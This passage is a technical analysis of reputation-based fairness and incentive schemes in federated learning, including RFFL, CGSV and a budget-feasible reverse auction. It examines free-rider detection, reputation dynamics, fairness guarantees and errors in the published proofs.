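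The power-law split is more informative because the smallest client reached only 72% when training alone. Under the rescaling attack, that client reached 86% with RFFL, so it clearly benefited from the federation. When the attackers instead randomly inverted the values in their updates, it reached just 73%.

RFFL removed free-riders that sent random updates within five rounds. This looks too fast for λ = 0.95, because the threshold is a third of a client's starting reputation, and a client scoring zero every round should take 22 rounds to fall below it.

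The likely explanation is the rule that reputations add up to 1. Cosine scores do not add up to 1, and honest scores are usually much larger than 1/N. Write C for the sum of all clients' scores in a round. Since the old reputations add up to 1, the new ones add up to λ + (1−λ)·C before the server rescales them. Dividing by this total gives

r(t) = λ′·r(t−1) + (1−λ′)·c(t)/C, with λ′ = λ / (λ + (1−λ)·C)

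The result is still an exponentially weighted average, but it averages each client's share of the total score and uses a history weight of λ′. This equals the original history weight only when C is 1. If ten honest clients each score 0.5, C is 5 and λ′ is 0.95/1.20, or 0.79. The half-life then drops from 13.5 rounds to 3, and a client scoring zero falls below the threshold in the 5th round.

| Honest clients, each scoring 0.5 | Effective history weight λ′ | Half-life (rounds) | Round in which a client scoring 0 is out |
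|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 5.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1 |

The printed algorithm includes the sum-to-one rule among its definitions but does not list rescaling as a step, so it is unclear whether the server rescales before or after it checks the threshold. Checking the threshold first delays removal only from the 5th round to the 6th.

The 2020 paper also reports removal within five rounds, but with λ = 0.8. At that setting, removal takes 5 rounds even without rescaling, and 2 with it. If the 2021 paper carried the result over from the earlier experiments, removal at λ = 0.95 may not take five rounds.

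Real free-riders should also last a little longer than in the table, because the server compares each update with a combined update that includes it. Suppose ten honest clients send updates with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to one another, and two free-riders send random noise. In the first round, the noise scores 0.18 and the honest updates score 0.51. The free-riders' scores then fall along with their reputations, and at λ = 0.95 the server removes them in the 8th round.

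The shorter memory leaves more noise in each client's average. With ten clients, it is about 0.34 of the noise in a single score, instead of the 0.16 that λ = 0.95 would normally give. The memory also depends on how many clients take part, so a λ that works well for ten may leave almost no memory for a hundred. A server can avoid this by dividing each score by C before averaging. The reputations then add up to 1 automatically, and the history weight is exactly λ.

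Rescaling also makes the threshold relative to the other clients' scores. A client's reputation settles near c/C, so it stays above 1/(3N) only if its typical score is at least a third of the average across clients. Without rescaling, a client in a federation of ten would eventually be safe from removal if its cosine score averaged more than 0.033, however well the others did.

### Free-riders that imitate the shared model

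Random updates are the easiest kind to detect. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022), which proposes a competing detector called WEF-Defense, tested RFFL against three kinds of free-rider in groups of ten clients and recorded the best accuracy the free-riders obtained. On MNIST with uniform data, free-riders that sent random numbers got about 11%. Those that returned the shared model with noise added got 55% when there was one of them and 68% when there were three. Those that sent the difference between the last two shared models got 88% when there was one and 79% when there were three, compared with 98% under FedAvg.

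The difference between two shared models points in the direction the model has just moved, so it can resemble an honest update. If this imitation scores well in every round, no value of λ will expose it. RFFL did better on CIFAR-10, where free-riders using the same trick got only 21%, so the weakness depends on the dataset.

In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) lists RFFL among the methods that can't detect clients who start honestly and free-ride later, and argues that scores built on past behaviour make such changes hard to see. This criticism seems too harsh for free-riders that switch to random updates. An honest client with an average reputation has the same score it started with, 1/N, so if it switches to random updates, RFFL should remove it about as quickly as a client that sent them from the start.

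Nakamura's experiments with WEF-Defense help to separate the effect of memory from the quality of the score. WEF-Defense detects free-riders using a record, accumulated over all rounds, of which model weights change most. In the experiments, three in ten clients trained honestly for two rounds and then stopped training. Detection was measured by F1 score, which is 1 when the detector catches every free-rider and flags no honest clients. On MNIST with uniform data, the score was 0.31 when the free-riders sent noisy copies, and using only the current round raised it to 0.93. When they sent the difference between shared models, the score was 0.20 with or without the earlier rounds.

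RFFL has become less common as a benchmark. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) compares its method with CFFL and three other fairness schemes, but not with RFFL.

### When reputation sets the yardstick

RFFL scores each update by comparing it with a combined update that already depends on reputation. A group of clients with more reputation pulls the combined update towards its own updates, which raises the group's next scores and therefore its reputation.

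Suppose that λ = 0.95, four honest clients all send the same update, and six attackers all send another at right angles to it. Every client starts with a reputation of 0.1. In the first round, the honest clients score 0.55 and the attackers 0.83. After rescaling, the honest clients' reputations fall to 0.094, so the next combined update lies closer to the attackers' update, and the same honest updates now score 0.51. By the 15th round the honest clients' score is down to 0.16, and the server removes all four. If the server had weighted all clients equally in the combined update, the honest clients would have kept scoring 0.55 and their reputations would have settled at 0.077, well above the threshold.

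Xu and Lyu saw honest clients removed in this way. They put five honest MNIST clients together with 2, 5 or 10 attackers that had labelled images of the digit 1 as 7. In "almost all" of the six runs, the honest clients' reputations quickly fell below the threshold and only attackers remained. This suggests that at least one run with two attackers failed, even though most of its clients were honest. Xu and Lyu, however, present the failure as a problem of attackers in the majority.

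The accuracy figures do not show this failure. With 10 honest clients and 11 attackers, RFFL's best accuracy was 93.5% and it misread none of the 1s as 7s, while FedAvg misread 49% of them. RFFL's honest clients did well because they had left the federation and were training alone, where the attackers could not affect their models.

The example with right angles exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of update, since these attackers mislabel only one digit in ten. If the cosine similarity between the groups were even 0.1, the honest clients' scores would settle at 0.040 and the clients would stay. The real runs may have gone worse because the attackers are consistent. Once the model handles the correctly labelled digits well, honest updates are mostly noise, while the attackers all still push the model towards the same mistake. Xu and Lyu note that it is hard to tell such attackers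 from honest clients with little data or poor data.

Azz (2024) later found, in *Fair and Robust Federated Learning Under Byzantines*, that simple attacks can exploit the reputation system by taking reputation from honest clients until RFFL removes them. Azz also designed an attack that slowly shifts parts of the combined update and is meant to keep every client in, so that the final model is worse for all of them. Attacks were easier with few clients. Combining the updates with a method that limits the influence of outliers protected against the slow attack and improved accuracy even without an attack.

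### Honest clients with unusual data

The earlier calculation for free-riders sending noise depended only on their updates being at right angles to everyone else's. An honest client whose data resemble nobody else's can send updates like that too. It would get the same scores, so the server would also remove it in the 8th round and lose data that no other client has.

Noise in the scores can cause a less unusual client to be removed. Suppose nine clients have an average score of 0.5 and a tenth has an average of 0.3, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise of σ = 0.2. The threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.16, so the tenth client should stay. With the shortened memory, its reputation is below the threshold about 2% of the time. But a single dip removes it permanently, and the chance of at least one dip over 60 rounds is roughly 40%. If the history weight were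 really 0.95, that chance would be well below 1%.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Anonymous and Selfish Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning*, counted how many of ten honest clients RFFL removed. In their baseline runs with the Adam training method, the average was 1.0 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. When the free-riders trained once on a public dataset and used Adam to extrapolate all their later updates, the averages rose to 6.2 and 3.8. Each average combines runs with 1, 5 and 15 free-riders, so free-riders outnumbered honest clients in some runs.

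Lowering the threshold protects unusual clients but lets more bad ones stay. *MURIM* (2025), which describes a different reputation scheme, tested a range of thresholds with 100 clients, 10 of them dishonest. With uniform data, every threshold removed all the dishonest clients and no honest ones. With skewed data, low thresholds let some dishonest clients stay, while overly strict ones removed honest clients and reduced accuracy.

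Removal can also be temporary. *PoCQ* (2026), a scheme for federated learning without a central server, treats a rejected update as evidence but not proof that a client is malicious, because honest clients with skewed data can also have updates rejected. It freezes all reputations during the first rounds, when updates are most erratic. After that, when a client's reputation falls too low, PoCQ suspends the client for a fixed number of rounds and then readmits it with its starting reputation. Attackers are readmitted too, so the harm they can do depends on the length of the suspension. If detection takes 8 rounds and the suspension lasts 40, a persistent attacker is active in one round out of six.

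## The cosine gradient Shapley mechanism, which pays clients in model quality

RFFL gives weaker clients a weaker model and removes the weakest. Xu and colleagues, who include both designers of RFFL, kept the graded rewards but dropped the exclusion threshold, so every client can stay throughout training. Later papers often call their mechanism CGSV, after the cosine gradient Shapley value it uses to compute scores.

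### From a Shapley value to a cosine

A Shapley value averages what a client adds to every possible group of the others, so the server needs a way to value a group. Xu and colleagues first scale every update to the same length, Γ. They then define the value of group S as

v(S) = cos(u_S, u)

where u_S is the reputation-weighted sum of the group's updates and u is the combined update of all clients. A group is valuable if its updates point the same way as everyone's together. This needs no test set, but the server would still have to evaluate every group. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the exact value with the client's own cosine similarity, cos(uᵢ, u), which is also RFFL's score.

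The approximation can be very accurate. In the earlier example, clients A and B both send (2, 0) and client C sends (0, 1). When their updates are scaled to equal length and weighted equally, A and B each have a cosine of 0.89 and C has 0.45, so their shares of the total are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The exact cosine gradient Shapley values are 0.399, 0.399 and 0.202. But when the value of a group was the fall in test loss, C's share was 0.30. C's share is lower here almost entirely because the mechanism rewards agreement with the other clients, not because of the approximation.

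Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. It requires that every update has length Γ and that the inner product of each client's update with the combined update is at least 1/I in size, for some positive number I. Then

φᵢ − Lᵢ·cos(uᵢ, u) ≤ I·Γ²

where φᵢ is the exact value and Lᵢ is a scaling factor. The condition excludes any update at right angles to the combined one, which an honest client with unusual data might send. The proof also assumes that the updates within a group never nearly cancel out. The factors Lᵢ are then almost equal, and rescaling the scores removes them.

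Reducing Γ doesn't tighten the error bound, although Xu and colleagues say the error shrinks with the square of Γ. Halving Γ makes the inner products four times smaller, so I has to be four times larger and the bound stays the same. The combined update can't be longer than Γ, so the bound is never below 1 divided by the smallest cosine. If one client has a cosine of 0.2, the bound is at least 5, although the exact values of all clients add up to only 1. A simulation with random vectors gives better support for using the cosine, which was faster to compute and closer to the exact values than a standard sampling method.

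### How much of the update a client receives

As in RFFL, the server averages the scores into reputations that add up to 1. It then sends client i, whose reputation is rᵢ, this share of the entries in the combined update:

shareᵢ = tanh(β·rᵢ) / maxⱼ tanh(β·rⱼ)

The tanh function rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at 1. The top client again gets the whole update and the others get its largest entries, while a client with zero or negative reputation gets nothing. Xu and colleagues call β the degree of altruism. A higher β brings the shares closer together, and as β grows without limit, every client gets the whole update, as in ordinary federated learning.

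The paper illustrates this with five clients that each hold 600 MNIST images. Three of the clients have randomly corrupted labels. The table gives the average scores and the average percentage of entries withheld at β = 1, followed by the formula's results for those average scores at three values of β.

| Client | Corrupted labels | Average score | Withheld in the test | Formula, β = 1 | Formula, β = 2 | Formula, β = 10 |
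|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% | 41.8% | 37.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.6% | 59.4% |
| 4 | none | 0.331 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | none | 0.342 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores add up to almost exactly 1, so they are probably rescaled reputations. The formula would have the server withhold slightly more from the noisy clients than it did in the test. This would happen if the reputations were closer together in the early rounds, because averaging the shares from each round gives a different result from calculating the shares from average reputations.

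Xu and colleagues tested values of β from 1 to 2, a range in which it hardly matters. Reputations that add up to 1 are small numbers, and for small numbers tanh is nearly a straight line. The effect is weaker still with more clients. They also derive how large β must be to guarantee every client a share of at least c when no reputation falls below r:

β ≥ ln((1+c)/(1−c)) / (2r)

To guarantee client 3 half of the entries, β would have to be about 12.8.

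Withholding 83% of the entries removes much less than 83% of the update, because the server still sends the largest ones. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the largest 17% would hold about 60% of the update's squared length. But the omissions accumulate, because each client adds what it receives to its own copy of the model and the server never sends the missing entries later. In the test, the more corrupted a noisy client's labels were, the further its model ended up from the server's. The three noisy clients' models also had higher training losses.

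### What the fairness theorem requires

The theorem compares two clients in a single round late in training, when the server's model has almost settled. Suppose one client's reputation is at least as high as the other's, and its model starts the round closer to the server's by at least twice the length of the partial update it will receive. Then its training loss after the round is no higher than the other client's.

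The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. It assumes that the stronger client is already ahead, without explaining how it got there. The proof also requires the curvature of the loss function to be at most L everywhere and at least μ everywhere, with L no larger than μ. These conditions can hold together only if the curvature is the same at every point and in every direction, which makes the loss a perfectly round bowl. In such a bowl, a model closer to the bottom always has a lower loss, but the loss of a neural network doesn't have this shape.

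The printed proof also wrongly assumes that a client's distance from the server's model can change in one round by at most the length of the update the client receives. The server's model moves too, so the correct limit is the length of the part withheld from the client. Requiring a lead of twice the length of the part withheld from the weaker client would repair this step.

### Fairness, accuracy and running time

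The experiments mainly compared CGSV with ECI, which computes Shapley values from accuracy on a validation set and sets each client's share of the update in proportion to them. The table gives average test accuracy (in percent) and fairness, using the same fairness measure and numbers of clients as the RFFL table. CGSV used β = 1.

| Data and split | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, ECI | Accuracy, CGSV | Fairness, FedAvg | Fairness, ECI | Fairness, CGSV |
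|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, equal | 93 | 94 | 96 | −0.46 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, power law | 92 | 92 | 94 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, uneven classes | 53 | 53 | 74 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, equal | 48 | 49 | 61 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, power law | 47 | 47 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 32 | 31 | 35 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MR, power law | 51 | 56 | 62 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
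| SST, power law | 33 | 33 | 35 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

ECI was fairer than CGSV on both skewed splits of MNIST, on MR, and with twenty clients holding power-law shares of MNIST (0.99 against 0.96). CGSV was more accurate throughout. However, the FedAvg accuracies are the same ones that look too low in the RFFL comparison. Simply having clients take turns downloading updates did slightly better than CGSV on both review datasets, with averages of 63% and 36%.

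FedAvg's three fairness correlations for CIFAR-10 with ten clients are identical to those printed in the appendix for five clients, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The correlation also becomes unstable when all clients do well. With MNIST split among five clients by a power law, it fell from 0.996 at β = 1.5 to −0.34 at β = 2, while the average accuracy stayed at 96% and the highest at 97%.

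CGSV's clearest advantage is speed. With ten clients on MNIST, it added 5 seconds to training, compared with 22 for CFFL and 11,938 (over three hours) for ECI, whose overhead was 141 times the training time. On CIFAR-10, CGSV added 55 seconds and ECI added 16 hours. With only five clients and the review datasets, ECI took 5 to 10 times as long as CGSV, so a small federation that agrees on a validation set could still use ECI.

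### Two kinds of memory

Xu and colleagues used a history weight of 0.95. They report that weights of at least 0.8 and below 1 worked well, but they don't give results for individual values. As in RFFL, rescaling the reputations makes the mechanism forget earlier rounds faster than it would with λ alone.

In one test, three clients held data with different numbers of classes. The client with the most classes seemed to contribute little at first, but its reputation soon recovered. Weighting recent rounds more heavily helps with this kind of error because the misleading early scores count for less over time.

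The starting value may have made the error worse. Every reputation starts at zero, and the server weights each update by its client's previous reputation, so the first combined update is zero if the method is implemented as written. A zero update has no direction, so the server can't compute any cosines. The copy of the paper on Xu and colleagues' university website also has a starting value of zero, and the README in their code repository doesn't give one.

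Weighting all clients equally in the first round would solve this problem, but if reputations start at zero, the first scores would still determine the whole reputation. If three clients each start at one third instead and λ is 0.95, the first round determines at most 14% of the reputation, which gives much more protection against a misleading first score.

A misjudgment affects a client's model for much longer than it affects the client's reputation. The server and the clients start from the same model, so the difference between the server's model and a client's is the sum of everything the server has withheld from that client. Suppose the server misjudges a client for ten rounds and then sends it every entry for the next fifty. The client's reputation recovers fully, but its model stays as far from the server's as it was after round ten. Lowering λ shortens the period of misjudgment but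 doesn't restore what the server withheld during it.

### The "rich get richer" objection

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, object that giving strong clients better models widens the gap between them and weak clients, who may then leave and take useful data away. CGSV's procedure could widen the gap further. A client with a low reputation trains from an incomplete model, so its next update may fit the server's model less well and earn a lower score. Its update also has less weight in the next combined update.

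Lin and colleagues tested CGSV with five clients and noisy labels, and the clients' models failed to converge. In another of their tests, thirty clients had different amounts of noise in their images. The clients' average accuracy on MNIST, measured throughout training, was 48.5% under CGSV, about the same as when they trained alone (48.1%). On images of colorectal tissue, it was 15% under CGSV and 20% alone.

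The objection fits some results better than others. In *CYCle*, Tastan and colleagues tested CGSV with five clients, one of which held 80% of CIFAR-10. Compared with training alone, the clients' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.3, and the client with the most data did worse. Weak clients may therefore get worse models than the server's without the strongest client gaining anything.

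### Full models at different intervals

The remedy of Lin and colleagues has two phases. At first, every client gets the same model while the server takes a plain average of each client's contribution scores over all rounds. A statistical test (Hotelling's) checks whether the averages are still changing. Once they have settled, the server freezes them and begins to reward clients. It makes k random draws per round, in which client i has probability

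pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/β)

where sᵢ is its average score and β is again a setting that makes rewards more equal as it rises. Every client that is drawn receives the complete current model. The rest wait.

If a client has a chance q of being drawn at least once in a round, its model is on average (1−q)/q rounds old. (Lin and colleagues print q² in the denominator, which ranks the clients in the same order.) With 30 clients and 12 draws per round, the average age is 2 rounds for a client with an average chance of being drawn and 24 rounds for a client with a tenth of that chance per draw. Each download brings the client's model fully up to date, so early losses don't persist as they do in CGSV.

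Lin and colleagues prove that clients with higher scores can expect to reach a good model sooner. They also prove that all clients converge at the same rate in the long run if the lowest-scoring client never has to wait much longer than the server's model takes to converge. In the test with thirty clients, their method raised the worst client's accuracy on MNIST from 44% under CGSV to 60%, and the correlation between noise and loss from 0.56 to 0.65. Raising β from 1/150 to 1/10 made accuracies more equal but reduced that correlation to 0.12.

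Freezing the scores creates a different incentive problem. The first phase took about a fifth as long as the second, so a client that stops making an effort after the first sixth of the project keeps its chance of being drawn. A plain average is the natural choice if clients are honest and the character of their data doesn't change over time, as Lin and colleagues assume, but a self-interested client would have an incentive to work only at the beginning.

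### Guarantees for the long run

Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, vary the number of other clients whose updates a client receives. The server measures client i's contribution p in each round and computes

reward rate = min{(p/ceiling)^(1−κ), 1}

A client with a reward rate of 0.4 in a federation of 50 gets the average of its own update and the updates of 20 randomly chosen others. The setting κ, between 0 and 1, makes the rates more equal. The ceiling is a fixed number because Wu and colleagues found a weakness in measuring rewards against the top contributor, as CGSV also does when setting its shares. Under that scheme, clients who all contribute equally little still receive the full reward, and this can be an equilibrium. A fixed ceiling avoids that problem, but clients gain nothing by contributing more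 than the ceiling.

Clients that contribute more get a better performance guarantee under this scheme. But if even one client contributed less than the maximum, Wu and colleagues' analysis could not guarantee that any client's model would reach the optimum, including the best contributor's. This is because clients train from different models, and the errors of the weaker models spread through the clients' updates. The solution was to replace each client's model, with a small probability q in every round, by a common reference model. Every client's model then converges to the optimum in the long run, provided that the reward rate behind the reference model doesn't shrink too quickly. The proof assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

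The scheme has no running reputation, but the replacements still make older rounds count less. What a client received k rounds ago affects its model only if no replacement has happened since, which has probability (1−q)ᵏ. An exponentially weighted average with λ = 1−q has the same weighting, with a half-life of 69 rounds at q = 0.01. The performance bound contains the same factor, although it also gives extra weight to early rounds, when the training steps are larger.

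Forgetting weakens the link between contribution and reward. On CIFAR-100, with unequal amounts of data, raising q from 0 to 0.01 improved the models but lowered the fairness correlation from 0.88 to 0.61. Wu and colleagues reply that clients who leave early still miss out on the best model, and that contributions matter as long as training is finite. But a free-rider can save the reference model each time it receives it. At q = 0.01 its latest copy is about 100 rounds old on average, which matters little once the model has nearly stopped improving.

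In a test where contribution meant how often each of 50 clients took part, CGSV had a correlation of 0.90, but its clients' average accuracy was 6%, and none did as well as it would have by training alone. Wu and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.94 and an average accuracy of 44%, and every client did at least as well as it would have alone.

### Reputations between pairs of clients, and other successors

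CYCle has no server. Each client keeps its own reputation for every other client and updates it with an exponentially weighted average that starts from the first score rather than from zero as in CGSV. To score client B, client A computes two gradients on its own data, one for predicting its own labels and one for imitating B's predictions. If they point the same way, B's predictions are probably right on A's data. B's score therefore depends on A's labels, not on agreement with the majority. B's reputation is the probability that A then shares what B needs to learn from A's model. At fixed intervals, all clients must share regardless of reputation, so a client whose reputation has dropped to zero can earn new scores.

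Tastan and colleagues judge fairness by clients' average gain over training alone and by how much the gains differ between clients. In the test where one client held 80% of the data, CYCle's average gain was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8. When the classes were skewed, CGSV had a higher average gain than CYCle (7.9 points against 4.7), but its gains varied three times as much. Aiming for equal gains departs from collaborative fairness, because under that aim a client with 80% of the data should gain no more than one with 5%.

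*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) uses networks that can run at several widths and gives wider ones to clients that contribute more. It allocates the widths after training, though it also describes a version that does so during training. Rewards set only at the end can reflect each client's whole record, and no client has to train on an incomplete model, but clients receive nothing extra during training.

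Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, also treat the reward as a single decision. They measure a client's contribution by the percentage improvement it brings to each group, and set the quality of its model to

(contribution / highest contribution)^ρ × quality of the best model

The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, serves a similar purpose to CGSV's β but is easier to control. A client with an eighth of the highest contribution gets 12.5% of the best quality at ρ = 1, 35% at ρ = 0.5 and all of it at ρ = 0. The effect of ρ, unlike that of β, doesn't change with the number of clients, because it depends only on the ratio of a client's contribution to the highest one.

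## A reverse auction in which reputation falls faster than it rises

CGSV rewards clients with a better model, which is valuable only to clients that want the model. A company that trains on strangers' phones has to pay the owners money, so it must decide which clients to hire and at what price. Zhang, Wu and Pan (2022) designed a reverse auction for this, in which the clients are the sellers and each bids the price it will accept for its work.

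The company, known as the publisher, has a fixed budget for each task (a complete training job). It ranks clients by their bid divided by their reputation, hires from the top of the list, and pays them after the task according to their performance. Reputation is measured over tasks instead of rounds, and it limits how much each client can earn.

### Hiring and the cap on pay

The three researchers had already used this ranking in an earlier scheme, RRAFL. According to the survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (2021), reputation in RRAFL indirectly measures data quality. The cap on pay comes from Singer's *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010), which studied how a buyer with a fixed budget can get sellers to reveal their true costs. VCG, the textbook auction for getting honest bids, can overspend badly. In one of Singer's examples, it pays every seller but one an amount equal to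 the whole budget.

Singer's rule ranks sellers by price per unit of value and hires down the list for as long as

bid ≤ budget × (seller's value / total value of everyone hired so far, including this seller)

With reputation as the value and a made-up budget of 100, the auction might go like this:

| Client | Reputation | Bid | Bid per unit of reputation | Highest acceptable bid | Cap on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
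| A | 0.8 | 16 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 38.5 | 25 |
| C | 0.6 | 24 | 40 | 31.6 | 30 |
| D | 0.4 | 20 | 50 | 17.4 | not hired |

The caps in the last column follow from

cap = reputation × min(budget / total reputation of those hired, bid per unit of the first client turned away)

Here the first term is 100/1.9, or 52.6, and the second is D's 50, so the publisher pays at most 50 per unit of reputation. With the first term alone, the caps would add up to exactly the budget. The second term and poor performance can only reduce that total, so the publisher never overspends.

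In Singer's auction these amounts are the actual payments, and they make honest bidding the best strategy. B wins with any bid below 25, loses with any bid above it, and is paid 25 if it wins, whatever it bid. Bidding above its cost can only lose B a job that would have paid enough, and bidding below its cost can only win it a job that pays too little.

### Scoring a task

Zhang, Wu and Pan score each client on validation samples and give the hard samples more weight. Plain accuracy can hide large differences between clients, because almost any model gets the easy samples right. Suppose 90 of 100 samples are easy and 10 are hard. Two clients get all the easy samples right, but one gets 2 of the hard samples right and the other gets 8. Their plain accuracies are 92% and 98%. If each hard sample counts nine times as much as an easy one, their scores are 60% and 90%.

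Because the weighting puts half of the total weight on ten samples, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the score a lot. In this example, the score is about as noisy as an accuracy measured on 36 equally weighted samples. Mislabelled samples are also likely to look hard, so the weighting may favour them.

### One bad task outweighs one good one

The reputation is an average in which the newest score's weight varies, so a client loses reputation easily and regains it slowly. For a client with a reputation of 0.5, a score of 0.8 on its first good task raises its reputation by about 0.10, but a score of 0.2 on its first bad task lowers it by about 0.21, although both scores are 0.3 from 0.5. The newest score therefore has a weight of about one third when reputation rises and 0.7 when it falls, so the weight on the client's history, λ, is about 0.67 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

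If everyone else stayed the same, a good task would raise client B's cap from 25 to 30. A bad task would lower B's reputation to 0.29, so its bid of 15 would come to 52 per unit of reputation, and D would rank above B and take its place. B could then win only by bidding less than 14.5, which is below its cost. If B isn't hired, it gets no new score to help it recover.

The asymmetry helps against on-off behaviour. Under an ordinary average with λ = 0.8, a client whose scores alternate between 1 and 0 stays well above a cut-off of one third. With the weights fixed at one third for rises and 0.7 for falls, its reputation would alternate between 0.42 and 0.13, dropping below the cut-off within its first few bad tasks. Fan and colleagues' simulations of online sellers also supported a faster fall.

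### The charge for noise

An honest client with noisy scores can produce the same sequence as a client that alternates on purpose. Consider a client that scores 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, so that its true average is 0.5. Write u for the weight of the newest score when reputation rises and d for the weight when it falls. In the long run the average rise and the average fall must balance, so the average reputation r satisfies

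u·(0.8 − r) = d·(r − 0.2)

With u = 1/3 and d = 0.7, r is 0.39. The client loses 0.11 of reputation only because its scores vary. A client that scored 0.45 every time would rank above it, despite contributing less on average. A longer record doesn't help, because the balance point is too low.

The same thing happens with other patterns of noise. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that an average with unequal weights for rises and falls converges to an expectile if the scores are independent draws from one distribution and the weights shrink at a suitable gradual rate. This is the point where the distances to higher scores, weighted by u, balance the distances to lower scores, weighted by d. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives its level as u/(u+d), which is 0.32 here. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*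 (2019) notes that the expectile at a level of one half is the ordinary mean, so equal weights bring no such penalty.

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expectile at level 0.32 is about 0.3σ below the mean. A client with a true average of 0.55 and σ = 0.3 would settle at 0.46, ranking below a client with a true average of 0.50 and σ = 0.1, which would settle at 0.47. A publisher that needs dependable clients might accept this. But if the noise comes from a small or badly chosen validation set, the client loses reputation because of the publisher's measurement error.

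Zhang, Wu and Pan call any client that scores below its own past average "dishonest". By that definition, a client whose scores scatter evenly around a steady level counts as dishonest in about half its tasks. The label also depends on the client's past scores, so a 0.6 counts as honest for a client averaging 0.5 and dishonest for one averaging 0.7.

Other asymmetric rules can be harsher. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), a scheme for selecting clients, gives every client a starting reputation of 1. When a round raises the shared model's error too much, the server multiplies the reputation of every client in that round by a penalty rate below 1. After a successful round, it multiplies their reputations by a recovery rate slightly above 1, up to the maximum of 1. Honest clients that share a round with an attacker therefore lose reputation too.

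The paper describes this loss as momentary, but how long it lasts depends on how often rounds fail. With a penalty rate of 0.8 and a recovery rate of 1.05, for example, a client needs five good rounds to make up for one bad one. If more than 18% of its rounds fail, its reputation shrinks towards zero, even if the failures are never its fault. An average of scores would instead settle between the scores of the good rounds and those of the bad ones.

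### What effort earns under a cap

A client that does better than its past record still gets no more than its cap in the current task, so the extra effort can benefit it only by raising its next cap. With an ordinary average and no cap, a single good round raises all later payments a little, which is where the earlier pay-off formula comes from. In this auction, a good round may not raise later payments at all.

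Suppose the price stays at 50 per unit of reputation, and a client gets its full cap if it matches or beats its reputation and proportionally less if it falls short. A client that always scores 0.5 earns 25 per task. If it scores 0.6 once, its reputation rises to 0.53 and its next cap to 26.7. But when it goes back to scoring 0.5, it falls short of its new reputation and still earns 25. The client gains nothing from the single improvement unless its higher reputation decided whether it was hired.

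If the same client scores 0.4 once, it earns 20 in that task instead of 25. Its reputation then falls to 0.43, and it loses another 10.5 over the following tasks while its cap recovers, so the lapse costs it 15.5 in total. A permanent improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 eventually earns the client 5 more per task, but it misses out on 15 in total while its reputation catches up. The rule therefore rewards steady work and lasting improvements, and gives clients little reason to make an exceptional effort on a task that matters more than usual.

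Noise reduces the client's earnings in two ways under these assumptions. The client that scores 0.8 or 0.2 has an average reputation of 0.39, so its cap averages about 20. It earns the full cap after a good task and 10 after a bad one, or about 15 on average. A client that always scored 0.5 would earn 25 for the same average contribution.

### What the truthfulness proof covers

Zhang, Wu and Pan proved that their auction is truthful, stays within the budget, runs efficiently and never leaves an "honest" client worse off. To prove truthfulness, they assume that a client's performance doesn't depend on its bid and that tasks are independent of each other. Singer's theorem then seems to apply, because a winner would still win with a lower bid, and a client's cap is the highest bid with which it could have won.

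But the theorem requires winners to be paid that threshold, and the publisher treats it only as a maximum. Suppose B, with a cost of 15 and a cap of 25, expects a bad task that will earn it only 10. If B bids its true cost of 15, it wins the job and loses 5. B would do better to bid 30, which is above its cap, and lose the auction. The argument for honest bidding is therefore complete only for clients that expect to receive their full cap, and with noisy scores most clients can expect somewhat less.

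The first assumption is doubtful when clients can choose how much effort to put in. A client that has bid low to win a job may cut its costs by training less. Paying by performance discourages this, but the proof doesn't compare the savings with the loss in pay.

The second assumption leaves out the main purpose of a reputation, which is to affect later tasks. After its bad task, B has a reputation of 0.29. If only the current task mattered, it should bid its cost of 15 and lose. If it bids 14, it wins, and a good score earns it 14.5, half a unit less than its cost. With the same weights as before, its reputation then recovers to 0.46 and its next cap is 23, which is 8 above its cost. Bidding below cost is therefore the better plan over two tasks. A newcomer has the same reason to underbid, and so does an attacker, who can build a good reputation this way before sending harmful updates.

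### SBRO-FL, in which reputation affects only selection

*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) also combines bids with an asymmetric reputation. Its scheme, SBRO-FL, scores contributions with Shapley values and chooses the group of clients with the highest reputation-weighted utility that the budget allows. The formula for past performance comes from prospect theory, a theory of human decisions in which a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The printed formula omits the minus sign in the branch for losses, so taken literally it would count losses in a client's favour.

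A client's Shapley value can fall simply because another client with similar data has joined. Under an asymmetric update, a temporary drop like this lowers the client's reputation by more than an equal rise would restore.

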